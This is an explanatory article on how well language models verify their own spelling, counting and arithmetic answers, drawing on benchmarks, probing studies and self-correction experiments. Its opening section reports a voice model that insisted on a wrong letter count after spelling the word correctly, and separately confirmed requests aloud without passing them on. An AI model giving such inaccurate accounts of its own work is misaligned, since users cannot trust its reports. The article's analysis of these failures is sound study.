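# How reliably language models check their own answers in spelling, counting and arithmetic

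## What counts as a check, and why simple tasks test it well

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, write text by predicting what comes next. Their answers often include signs of checking. A model may reread what it wrote, add "let me double-check", lay out its steps, give the same answer several times or state that it is sure. It takes experiments to find out whether any of these signs separates right answers from wrong ones, and the cleanest experiments use tasks with an exact answer, such as spelling a word, counting its letters or multiplying two small numbers.

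One such task became the subject of a viral video on 13 September 2026. A content creator who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen", which has four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) reported that ChatGPT answered three, offered to go through the word, spelled it correctly letter by letter and then gave three again. Husk objected repeatedly, but the answer stayed the same, even though the output already contained everything needed to correct it. After about the fifth spelling ChatGPT said "Alright", but when Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, it said no, still three. Viewers' comments in The Poke's *This hilarious video of ChatGPT's struggle to spell 'Seventeen'* (2026) pick out a moment when it counted aloud: "E, that's three. E, that's still three."

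The voice also gave its underlying model as GPT-6, which was apparently wrong too. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied to Husk that voice mode was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that this model can hand searches or harder reasoning to a stronger frontier model, which works in the background while GPT-Live-1 continues the conversation. It did not do this in the video. Husk asked why a user's demand to double-check would not trigger the handover, and the employee called this a "good point".

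So the video is not evidence about GPT-6, but it does concern a product in use at the time. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* had announced the model's release to outside developers three days earlier. Husk had asked the model the same question at its launch in July, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* recorded its answer then as "two". A successor, GPT-Live-1.1, reached paying ChatGPT users on 15 October. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* reports OpenAI's claim that the new version recognises letters and numbers more reliably, which concerns hearing rather than counting, and adds that OpenAI published no test results for it. The same article mentions developers who found that GPT-Live-1 sometimes confirmed a request aloud without passing it to the model behind it.

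### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, chunks of text that are often a whole word or part of one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives D/EEP/SEE/K as an example of how the word DEEPSEEK may reach a model. This splitting is one reason models have trouble with letters. At each step the model takes the user's question and whatever it has already written, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. It never erases an earlier token. A later sentence can contradict the first answer, but the first answer stays in the text and influences everything after it.

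*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), a study of simple word-counting problems, distinguishes replies that give only the answer, replies that reason first and then answer, and replies that answer first and then explain. The order matters because an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, however careful the explanation looks.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In an invented example, a model is about to state the number of e's in "seventeen" and gives "three" a probability of 60%, "four" 30% and "two" 10%. At temperature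 1 the draws follow these probabilities. At 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, so a user who asks ten times gets "three" ten times, and the ten answers are no better evidence than one. At higher temperatures the answers can differ, so agreement among them can be informative.

A chain of thought is the steps that a model writes out before or alongside its answer. Since each written step becomes input for the next, a model that has spelled a word out can then work on the letters one at a time. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. Kalai and colleagues compare how two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek count the D's in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3, told to give only the number, returned 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled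 the word out, went through it letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

But GPT-Live-1 spelled its word out too. And a chain of thought does not help every model on every task. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly downloadable models on small problems about characters. Some of these models have a "thinking" switch. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes with 95.2% accuracy with thinking off and 88.6% with it on. Thinking made essentially no difference for Gemma4-31B on the tasks it already did almost perfectly. DeepSeek-R1-32B did better on several tasks with thinking on, but that comparison is less clean because the "off" setting does not really stop it from reasoning.

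Some experiments examine a model's internal computation as well as the text it writes. A model consists of layers, which are stages of computation that every token passes through in turn. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from activations, such as whether an answer is right. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another to see what effect they have. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which activations carried signals about factual accuracy, so a model's internal state may contain information about an error that its written review leaves out.

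### When a check is informative

A check is informative only so far as its verdict differs between right and wrong answers. This takes two numbers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which has models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, defines them plainly: the fraction of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the fraction of incorrect answers that it accepts. Call the first t and the second f, and let a be the share of answers that were right to begin with. The formula for how far to trust an approved answer is in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025):

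share of approved answers that are right = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

If t and f are equal, they cancel and the result is a. The user ends up exactly where they started, with the model's ordinary accuracy. This holds whether the checker approves everything or approves nine answers in ten without regard to their merits. Here are four imaginary checkers, each reviewing the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

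| Checker | Right answers approved (of 60) | Wrong answers approved (of 40) | Share of approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Approves 90% regardless | 54 | 36 | 60% |
| Approves 90% of right and 30% of wrong answers | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | no approvals |

The second checker is the misleading one in practice. Because it occasionally rejects an answer, it seems to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but its approval is no evidence that an answer is right. A single accuracy figure for the checker can obscure this. If a model is right 95% of the time, a checker that approves everything is also right 95% of the time, even though it never catches an error.

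Constant verdicts occur in real systems. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents, and some of those programs rejected every case they received, good or bad. In one batch of 222 programs, between 68 and 75 did this, depending on the conditions, and they produced more than 93% of all the false rejections. Such a program gets a balanced score of zero for its task, as would any program that always gives the same verdict. That seems right, because a checker that rejects everything is no better at telling right from wrong than one that approves everything, though it may seem more rigorous to the person using it.

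The same goes for how a model responds to an objection. Holding firm on "three" looked absurd because three was wrong, but giving way to every objection would be equally uninformative, since the model would abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones. For the same reason, the video alone cannot measure how well the model checks its answers. It shows GPT-Live-1 keeping one wrong answer through several reviews, all in one conversation and each with the earlier "three" still in the text. It doesn't show how the model reviews a correct count, which is also needed for the comparison.

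Six things commonly pass for checking, and the test applies to each:

- a second look at a finished answer, when a user asks the model to review what it wrote
- rechecking within a chain of thought, when the model writes "wait" or "let me verify" before it settles on an answer
- agreement across samples, when the same question brings the same answer several times
- visible steps, such as the letters that the voice spelled out for Husk
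- stated confidence, either as a percentage or as words like "definitely"
- external checks, which use something that the model's own first attempt did not supply, such as a calculator, a piece of code or another model

Not all of these checks give a yes or a no. Agreement and confidence come in degrees, so the user has to choose a cutoff, such as four matching answers out of five or a stated confidence of at least 90%. (Whether answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten is a separate question, called calibration.) Visible steps give no verdict until someone reads them and judges whether they are correct. A check can also detect an error without supplying the right answer, which is still useful to someone who can then use a calculator.

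### What spelling and sums can and cannot show

To estimate t and f, a researcher has to know for certain which answers are right. This is possible for letter counts and products because a program can compute them. A few lines of code can count the e's in a word, for example, without human graders or partial credit. Larni and colleagues built their benchmark on this property, scoring each answer against a correct answer that a program can compute.

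The tasks also need very little knowledge, which helps to isolate the checking. Kalai and colleagues separate errors about arbitrary facts from errors that arise because the model is poor at the task. Their example of an arbitrary fact is the birthday of one of the paper's authors, for which DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. If the date was never in the training data, rereading won't supply it, and we learn little about the model's checking when it fails to correct the answer. The number of e's in "seventeen" follows from the question itself, so a model that still gets it wrong after a second look isn't failing for lack of facts.

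Anyone can also repeat the test and make unlimited new items, which matters because famous examples become less informative. As Gizmodo observes, most models now give the right number of r's in "strawberry", but this may only mean that their developers trained them on it. Larni and colleagues tested random strings of letters alongside English words, and any particular random string is unlikely to be in a model's training data. Researchers can adjust the difficulty too. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) tested eight models on 10,000 words and found that errors depended mostly on the number of letters, especially repeated letters, and not on how common the word was. "Seventeen" is a hard word by that standard because it has four e's and two n's.

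A task must be hard enough to produce errors for a check to catch. In *SyntaxBench*, three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8%, from smallest to largest, at counting the characters in a string. At 95.8%, 400 strings yield about 17 wrong answers, which is a small sample for estimating how many errors a review would miss. As models improve at easy items, studies of checking have to use harder items, larger sets or weaker models, and results from weaker models may not hold for the strongest.

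Skill on short strings does not carry over to longer ones. Larni and colleagues also asked their models to extract the text between two given character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best result was 6.75%, from GPT-OSS-20B, the model with the highest overall score on the benchmark. The correct answer is as exact in this task as in the others, but the text is longer and there is more to keep track of. A check that works on a nine-letter word may therefore not work on several pages of text.

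A miscount also doesn't reliably predict poor performance on harder material. In the same week that GPT-Live-1 miscounted the e's in "seventeen" as two, OpenAI reported that the model substantially outperformed the previous voice mode on GPQA, a test of expert-level science. The GPQA runs used versions of GPT-5.5 in the background, so the two results come from different configurations of the same product and neither can be used to predict the other.

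Simple tasks may also understate how well models check other work. Checking a letter count means counting again, which is about as hard as the original task and open to the same slip. Many harder problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding the two prime factors of 7,387 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 89 = 7,387 takes one multiplication. A model that checks its letter counts badly could still be useful for checking work of that kind. Much other work has no such shortcut and no exact right answer. A summary or a legal argument can be partly right, and t and f are then only as good as the judgement of whoever marks the answers.

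## Where errors in spelling, counting and arithmetic come from

Whether a second attempt at a letter count corrects a mistake depends on what caused the mistake. If models made random slips, like a person who loses their place while counting, a second attempt would often be right. But if the same cause affects both attempts, the second will usually give the same wrong number. Most explanations of these errors start with the token.

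### What tokens hide

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that OpenAI's GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as three tokens: "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives each token as a number from a fixed vocabulary, without its letters, and looks up that number's embedding, a long list of values adjusted during training. The number doesn't indicate that "berry" has two r's, so the model has to learn this from whatever information about spelling its training text contains.

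A language model also has to learn the same spelling many times, because a capital letter, a leading space or a nearby punctuation mark changes how the word splits into tokens. Rabe and colleagues count 22 different tokens across the variants of "strawberry" that they tried. The word "apple" has 11 entries in GPT-4's vocabulary.

But a model doesn't need to see letters in order to count them. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves a simple point: the number of times a letter occurs in a text equals the sum of its occurrences in the separate tokens. For the r's in "strawberry" the sum is

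str (1) + aw (0) + berry (2) = 3

Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up. Boman reports no experiments, and the proof doesn't show that models learn to do this in training. The proof does rule out the simplest version of the token explanation, in which the information about letters is lost before the model starts processing the text.

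An experiment by Rabe and colleagues gives some idea of how much the missing spelling matters. They trained two small models on the same data in the same order, one with ordinary embeddings and the other with embeddings that also contained the letters of each token. On words of 4 to 10 letters, the extra information more than doubled letter-counting accuracy, from 12.6% to 27.4%, but the model that had it still got nearly three in four counts wrong. Neither model could reverse a word, and both typically wrote it forwards. These models have under a billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), so their low scores are weak evidence about commercial chatbots, but they do suggest that knowing the letters and counting them are separate problems.

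Boman's summary of the study of 10,000 words mentioned earlier also lists the number of tokens among the factors associated with errors. Long words tend to have more letters, more repeated letters and more tokens, so this association alone can't show that splitting words into tokens causes the errors.

### Spelling a word out

A model that can write out a word's letters can in principle then count them. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested how well four models of roughly 7 billion parameters spell. They took single tokens of at least five lowercase letters from each model's vocabulary, put three worked examples in the prompt and accepted a spelling only if every letter was right. Meta's Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86%. These scores don't strictly rank the two models because each was tested on its own list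 of tokens.

All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but stayed above 70% through the fifth. To find out why, Hiraoka and Inui trained probes to read letters from the embeddings. In three of the four models, a probe recovered the first letter with over 80% accuracy but did steadily worse on later ones. The embeddings apparently hold little of the spelling beyond the first letter.

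The rest appears deeper in the model. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on each layer in turn, accuracy jumped partway through, a little under halfway in Llama 3 8B, and approached 100% near the end in most of the models. So the model seems to reconstruct each letter just before writing it, with the letters already written as part of its input. This may explain a finding from earlier work, cited by Hiraoka and Inui, that models can spell out a whole token and still fail to name the letter at a given position. A model that names the fifth letter directly hasn't written the first four, so it doesn't have them as input.

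A written-out spelling is therefore useful for counting letters, but it can contain errors, most likely towards the end of a long token. The count can also be wrong even when the spelling is correct, as happened when GPT-Live-1 spelled "seventeen" for Husk.

### A right count that does not reach the answer

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of models that miscounted letters. They used 10,000 unfinished sentences, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the next token had to be the count. The right answers were spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, so random guessing would score 33%. Each answer came from a single pass through the layers, so the models could not spell out the word first.

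The test covered six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each came in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The base models scored close to the 33% that guessing would give, and the instruction-tuned ones about 40%. Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" for nearly every word, while Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly over the three possible answers. Most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between "1" and "2".

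From this behaviour alone, one would conclude that the models had no idea how many letters there were. Datta and colleagues then trained probes to read the count of a particular letter from the activations, and tested them on words that the probes had never seen. For Qwen2.5-3B they compared three positions in the text:

- at the individual tokens of the word, the probes were over 90% accurate in the early layers
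- at the last token of the word, where the model has to combine the pieces, they were reliably above 80%
- at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, they stayed below 80%

Some of the information is lost before the model answers, but much of it remains. The right count was also readable in cases where the model then gave a wrong one.

Datta and colleagues then looked for the layers that favour the wrong answer. They used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show what the model would have answered had it stopped there. At each layer they subtracted the probability of the right answer from that of the wrong answer the model eventually gave. This gap widened mainly in the last two layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms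 the information at each position. In Qwen2.5-3B the second-to-last feed-forward block widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9 and its feed-forward block by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block.

Activation patching gave weaker support. The researchers copied activations from a run on one word or letter into a run on another and found no attention head that specialised in carrying letter information to the answer. Contributions were small, each under 5%, and spread across many layers. One head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B consistently made the right answer less likely.

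Datta and colleagues conclude that these models compute the count and then suppress it, but the computation is better supported than the suppression. They measured the gap only on questions that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must be ahead by the end, so some widening is guaranteed. The informative finding is that the gap widens so late. The probes also have an easier task than the model, because each is trained for a single letter, while the model has to identify the relevant letter from the prompt. And the probe averages cover all letters, including rare ones that seldom occur twice in a word and so leave fewer counts to choose between. The probes' 80% and the model's 33% are therefore not directly comparable. Still, the probe results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models have no access to the letters.

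The larger and instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern, but the largest model tested has 9 billion parameters, and all the models tested are from earlier generations. It is an open question whether today's frontier models lose letter counts in this way.

### Favourite numbers

Models also miscount the words in a list, even though every item is visible and the task doesn't depend on letters hidden inside tokens. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly downloadable chat models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items, asking only for the number of items.

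Some lists contained common English words. Others contained random strings of consonants and digits, which take about four times as many tokens per item. If heavy splitting caused the errors, the random strings should have been harder. All seven models counted them more accurately:

| Model | Accuracy on common words | Accuracy on random strings | Wrong answers that were too low (common words) | Most frequent wrong answers (common words) |
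|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | 11% | 13, 14, 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | 46% | 12, 14, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | 75% | 12, 13, 8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | 92% | 12, 6, 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | 99% | 11, 10, 12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | 94% | 10, 11, 12 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | 95% | 11, 8, 9 |

More tokens clearly did not mean more errors here, but the comparison is imperfect. Random strings also look more different from one another than common nouns do, which may make them easier to tell apart.

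The wrong answers followed patterns that differed between models. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted all 20 lists of ten common words but only one of the 20 lists of eleven. On odd-length lists it usually gave a nearby even number, and "12" was its most common mistake. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the R1-Distill model and Gemma 2 27B also did much worse on odd lengths than on even ones. Other models made different errors. OLMo's wrong answers clustered on a few mid-range numbers, Llama nearly always counted too low, and the smaller Gemma 2 9B gave the same odd number for the longer lists, so it was sometimes right by chance.

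Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the habit, at least in Qwen. On common words, the base version of the 32-billion-parameter model was 47 percentage points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones. The gap was 77 points for the instruction-tuned version. Ait Hou and colleagues could examine samples of OLMo's training data but did not find a cause there.

As in the letter-counting study, the right number was usually present inside the model. When a model answered wrongly, a probe on its last layer still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for the same kind of probe trained on shuffled labels. Surprisingly, the wrong number the model was about to write was harder to recover from the same activations, at 40% to 76%. When trained only on lists of 3 to 10 items, the probe predicted about 10 for every longer list and was never right, so whatever the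 model holds internally is not a general counter.

The researchers also tried to repair the errors by reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward block. This corrected about 20% to 25% of the odd-length failures in two Qwen models and under 6% in Gemma 2 27B. On Qwen 2.5 32B, it fixed 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. The change pushed answers away from even numbers whether or not an even number was correct.

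### How far a model gets before its first mistake

Average accuracy can hide isolated failures on very easy problems. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes a measure that exposes them, the zero-error horizon, or ZEH. For a fixed model, prompt and type of problem, let Tₙ be all problems of size n or smaller, and let C be the problems that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding. Then

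ZEH = max { n : Tₙ ⊆ C }

In words, it is the largest size up to which the model makes no mistake at all. One size further on, there is at least one error. Sato tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on four tasks:

| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | A failure one size up | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger of the two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
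| Parity: is the number of 1s odd or even? | Length of the string | 4 | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Are the parentheses balanced? | Length of the string | 10 | An 11-character string | No | Yes |
| Fewest colours so that no two joined points match | Number of points | 4 | Five points joined by four lines | 2 | 3 |

A horizon of 126 is impressive in its way, since it means that GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products from 1 × 1 to 126 × 126 right. The other failures are harder to excuse. The string 11000 has two 1s, and only 30 strings of 0s and 1s are shorter. An 11-character string of parentheses can't be balanced, because every opening parenthesis needs a closing one and 11 is odd.

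The horizon marks a model's first error, so a single mistake can shorten it, and it is a poor measure of overall accuracy. Rewording the question can also lengthen or shorten it. Across five phrasings of the same multiplication question, the horizon of Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 26 to 43. A larger model can have a shorter horizon than a smaller one. Qwen2.5-3B makes fewer multiplication errors overall than the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but its first error comes at 16 rather than 21.

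Sato also examined the errors of seven Qwen2.5 models on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99. The smallest model made 4,412 errors and the largest 141. The share of errors that were off by an exact multiple of ten, up to 100, was 58% in the smallest model and 90% in the largest. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, gave 34 × 29 as 1,006 instead of 986. A person who slips while carrying a digit in long multiplication makes this kind of error, and GPT-5.2's 10,314 is also off this way, by exactly 100. Small models were also somewhat more likely to be right about products that occur often in web text, a link that nearly disappeared in the largest model. Sato takes this as a sign that small models partly remember a multiplication table and larger ones follow something like a procedure, which they sometimes carry out wrongly. This evidence is indirect, because error patterns alone can't show how a model adds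 or multiplies internally.

The four results in the table come from direct answers. For multiplication, the instruction was to give only the integer. On 22 January 2026, Sato also tried the parentheses string in ChatGPT's web version with GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. The model also often called the string balanced, so reasoning did not reliably fix this error. The trial was informal, with no count of successes and failures, so it gives no error rate for Thinking mode. It covered only this one string, so its result does not apply to 127 × 82 or 11000.

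### From "strawberry" to search results

The best-known error of this kind is miscounting the r's in "strawberry", which chatbots used to say had two. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* records some of the complaints from August 2024. The writer John Scalzi described arguing with a chatbot until it agreed that there were three, then asking again in the same conversation and getting the wrong number.

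The leading chatbots now answer the original question correctly, but they kept getting slight variants wrong for a long time afterwards. In November 2025 Rabe and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini all made mistakes on such variants. An extra r in the word and a stray parenthesis were enough to make Gemini fail. Made-up and misspelled words also caused errors. The researchers say they selected these examples from a few attempts, so the examples show that such failures were easy to find but not how common they were.

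Rabe and colleagues also argue that developers explicitly trained recent models on the "strawberry" question. Their evidence is a set of screenshots from January 2026, but a chatbot's replies can't show what it was trained on. People have also discussed the question so widely online that a model could learn the answer without its developers intending it. Either way, a model that had only memorized the answer would give the wrong count if the word were spelled with a fourth r.

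Google ran into the same problem in May 2026 with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* quotes its answer to a search about the company's name: "There are 2 'p's in the word Google". Shrivastava's *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words* gives more examples from the technology site TechCrunch. The feature found one r in "poop" and spelled journalism "journadism". It correctly found one p in "Trump" but spelled the name "Trpum".

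Google told TechCrunch that counting within words was a known challenge for language models and that it was working on the problem. In September, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Character Counter Tool* that AI Overviews had begun to show an interactive character counter to people searching for a website that offers one. The tool helps people who want to know the length of a text, which is different from answering a question about the p's in "Google".

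These examples are failures that people noticed and shared, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. No single figure describes how well AI handles simple tasks in late 2026. Performance depends on the product and the mode, as Larni and colleagues' mixed results with "thinking" showed, and on the exact question. GPT-5.2's successors, released since Sato tested it, may well have longer horizons.

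### Why a second attempt tends to repeat the error

A model that answers "1" to every letter count will answer "1" again when asked to recount. A model that counts eleven items as twelve will also repeat its error. Under greedy decoding, GPT-5.2 should repeat its wrong answer of 10,314 when given the same instruction and the same problem, 127 × 82.

Some counting errors persist when the question is reworded. Ait Hou and colleagues tried three other ways of asking for the number of items in lists of 10 to 15 items. With each wording, Qwen 2.5 32B was still 80 to 92 percentage points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones. The gap also remained when they presented the count as a programming task, in which the model had to state how many arguments it would pass to a tool.

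Sampling several answers doesn't remove this bias either. On lists of eleven items, once Qwen 2.5 32B had written the first digit, 1, it assigned a probability of 88.5% to 2 as the second digit and 11.1% to 1. At temperature 1, five independent draws from that point would all produce the wrong answer, "12", about 54% of the time. Someone comparing the five answers could mistake this self-consistent error for a correct count.

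Other errors are less consistent. A model that strongly favours no single answer, like the Llama models in the letter-counting experiment, may give a different number when asked again. The disagreement would at least show the user that the answers are unreliable, although the second answer is no more likely to be right than the first.

Accuracy improved far more when Ait Hou and colleagues had models list the items before giving the number. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B then reached 98% to 100% accuracy on both odd and even lengths. OLMo, which had been the worst of the seven on common words, reached 100% on even lengths and 97% on odd ones. The model has to actually write out the list, though. R1-Distill, a Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, could write out reasoning before it answered and still favoured even numbers. The researchers did not test it with explicit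 listing.

Checking an answer with a new method can still miss errors made by the old one. For example, one could check 127 × 82 = 10,314 by multiplying the last digits. 7 × 2 is 14, so the answer should end in 4, and it does. But carrying errors usually leave the last digit intact, so this test misses most of them. Adding up the digits works better. The digits of 127 add up to 10, and those of 10 add up to 1. The digits of 82 also reduce to 1, so the digits of the product must reduce to 1 × 1 = 1. The digits of the correct product, 10,414, reduce to 1, but those of 10,314 add up to 9.

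## Asking a model to look again at its answer

Many people check a chatbot's arithmetic by asking it to look again. The model answers a question, receives a review prompt such as "check each step and correct any errors", and writes a second reply that keeps or replaces the first answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no other help, such as a calculator, search results or a hint from someone who knows the right answer. In some versions, the model writes a critique of its answer before revising it.

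### Fixes, breaks and the break-even point

A review can end in four ways:

| First answer | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept | Broken |
| Wrong | Fixed | Missed |

GPT-Live-1's repeated reviews of "seventeen" all belong in the bottom-right cell. The fix rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the break rate, b, is the share of right answers that become wrong. (In the earlier formula for approved answers, f had a different meaning.) Let a be the model's accuracy before the review. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so fixes add (1 − a)f to the accuracy. Right answers make up a, so breaks subtract ab:

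new accuracy = a + (1 − a)f − ab

The review helps only if fixes outnumber breaks, which means that (1 − a)f must exceed ab. Dividing both sides by b(1 − a) gives the condition

f / b > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers for every wrong one. A model with 90% accuracy gets nine answers right for each one it gets wrong, so its fix rate has to be more than nine times its break rate. At 98% the factor is 49. The last column below shows what an imaginary review would do if it fixed 30% of wrong answers and broke 5% of right ones:

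| Accuracy before review | f must exceed b by a factor of | Accuracy after the imaginary review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 62.5% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.5% |
| 98% | 49 | 93.7% |

The fix and break rates are the same in every row. The review lowers accuracy in the last two rows because the model starts with fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to break. At a starting accuracy of about 86%, the review would leave accuracy unchanged. The table isn't a forecast, because real fix and break rates change with the task, and a model may be less likely to change its answers to easy problems. But it shows how a review prompt that works well on hard problems can lower accuracy on simple ones that the model mostly gets right.

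### Early promise and the answer key

Self-Refine, a 2023 method, had a model draft an answer, criticise it and revise it over several rounds. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, cite it as evidence that a model's own critique can improve its answers in some cases. They also describe the later objection that some of the gains in this literature depended on the experimenters knowing the right answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning. According to Stav and colleagues, models frequently failed to improve at reasoning tasks when they had to review their answers without feedback based on the right ones.

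If a program checks each answer against an answer key and asks the model to revise only the wrong ones, no right answer gets reviewed. That makes b in the formula zero, so accuracy can't fall, even if the model revises at random. Someone using a chatbot has no key, so they have to submit the right answers for review along with the wrong ones.

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) shows how little a gain of this kind can mean. Eight models wrote trick questions for a psychological test, and three of them also judged all the results. Only the failed questions went back for reflection and another attempt. The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but of the 567 second attempts that failed, 484 (85%) had the same kind of fault as the first. The researchers conclude that the successes came largely from chance. Writing trick questions is very different from arithmetic, but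 if only the wrong answers on a multiplication test went back for review, a model that kept repeating its errors would also raise its score through an occasional lucky answer.

### Where a second look helps

Stav and colleagues argue that the value of a review depends on the task. They tested five models at temperature 0 and submitted every answer for review, whether it was right or wrong. The most favourable task for review was SAT, in which a model must assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula holds. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. The other tasks included BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test.

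They report each of the four outcomes as a share of all questions. Dividing by the share of first answers that were right or wrong gives the fix and break rates, here for a selection of their results:

| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
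| BBEH, open answers | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |

On SAT, the reviews distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected three quarters of its errors and kept all its right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, it replaced 77% of its right answers with wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose slightly because 89% of its first answers were wrong and it had few right ones to lose. That rise was not statistically significant. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount, but it also lost most of its right answers. A higher score after a review is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise its errors, particularly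 when its first score was very low.

To test the idea further, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rate each BBEH task for how much reasoning it needed and how easy its answers were to verify. Tasks with higher ratings on either measure tended to gain more from review (correlations of 0.54 and 0.65). Because the ratings also come from language models, the researchers treat this result as only indicative.

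The word games are closer to spelling. In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word and learns after each guess which letters fit, so a model can check a candidate against the known letters before guessing it. Scores run from 0 for a failure to 1 for getting the word on the first guess. Reviewing each guess raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score from 0.088 to 0.275 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.307 to 0.365. Mistral Large scored near zero with or without reviews. All five models did slightly better at Hangman with reviews, but only DeepSeek V3.1's improvement was statistically significant. In Codenames, where the model gives a clue that links several words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower than without reviews.

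None of these tasks involves counting letters. Letter counting has no shortcut like the one in SAT, so there is no reason to expect the same fix rates. The SAT gains also come from comparing one pass with two, which doesn't separate the effect of checking the first answer from the effect of having more room to work.

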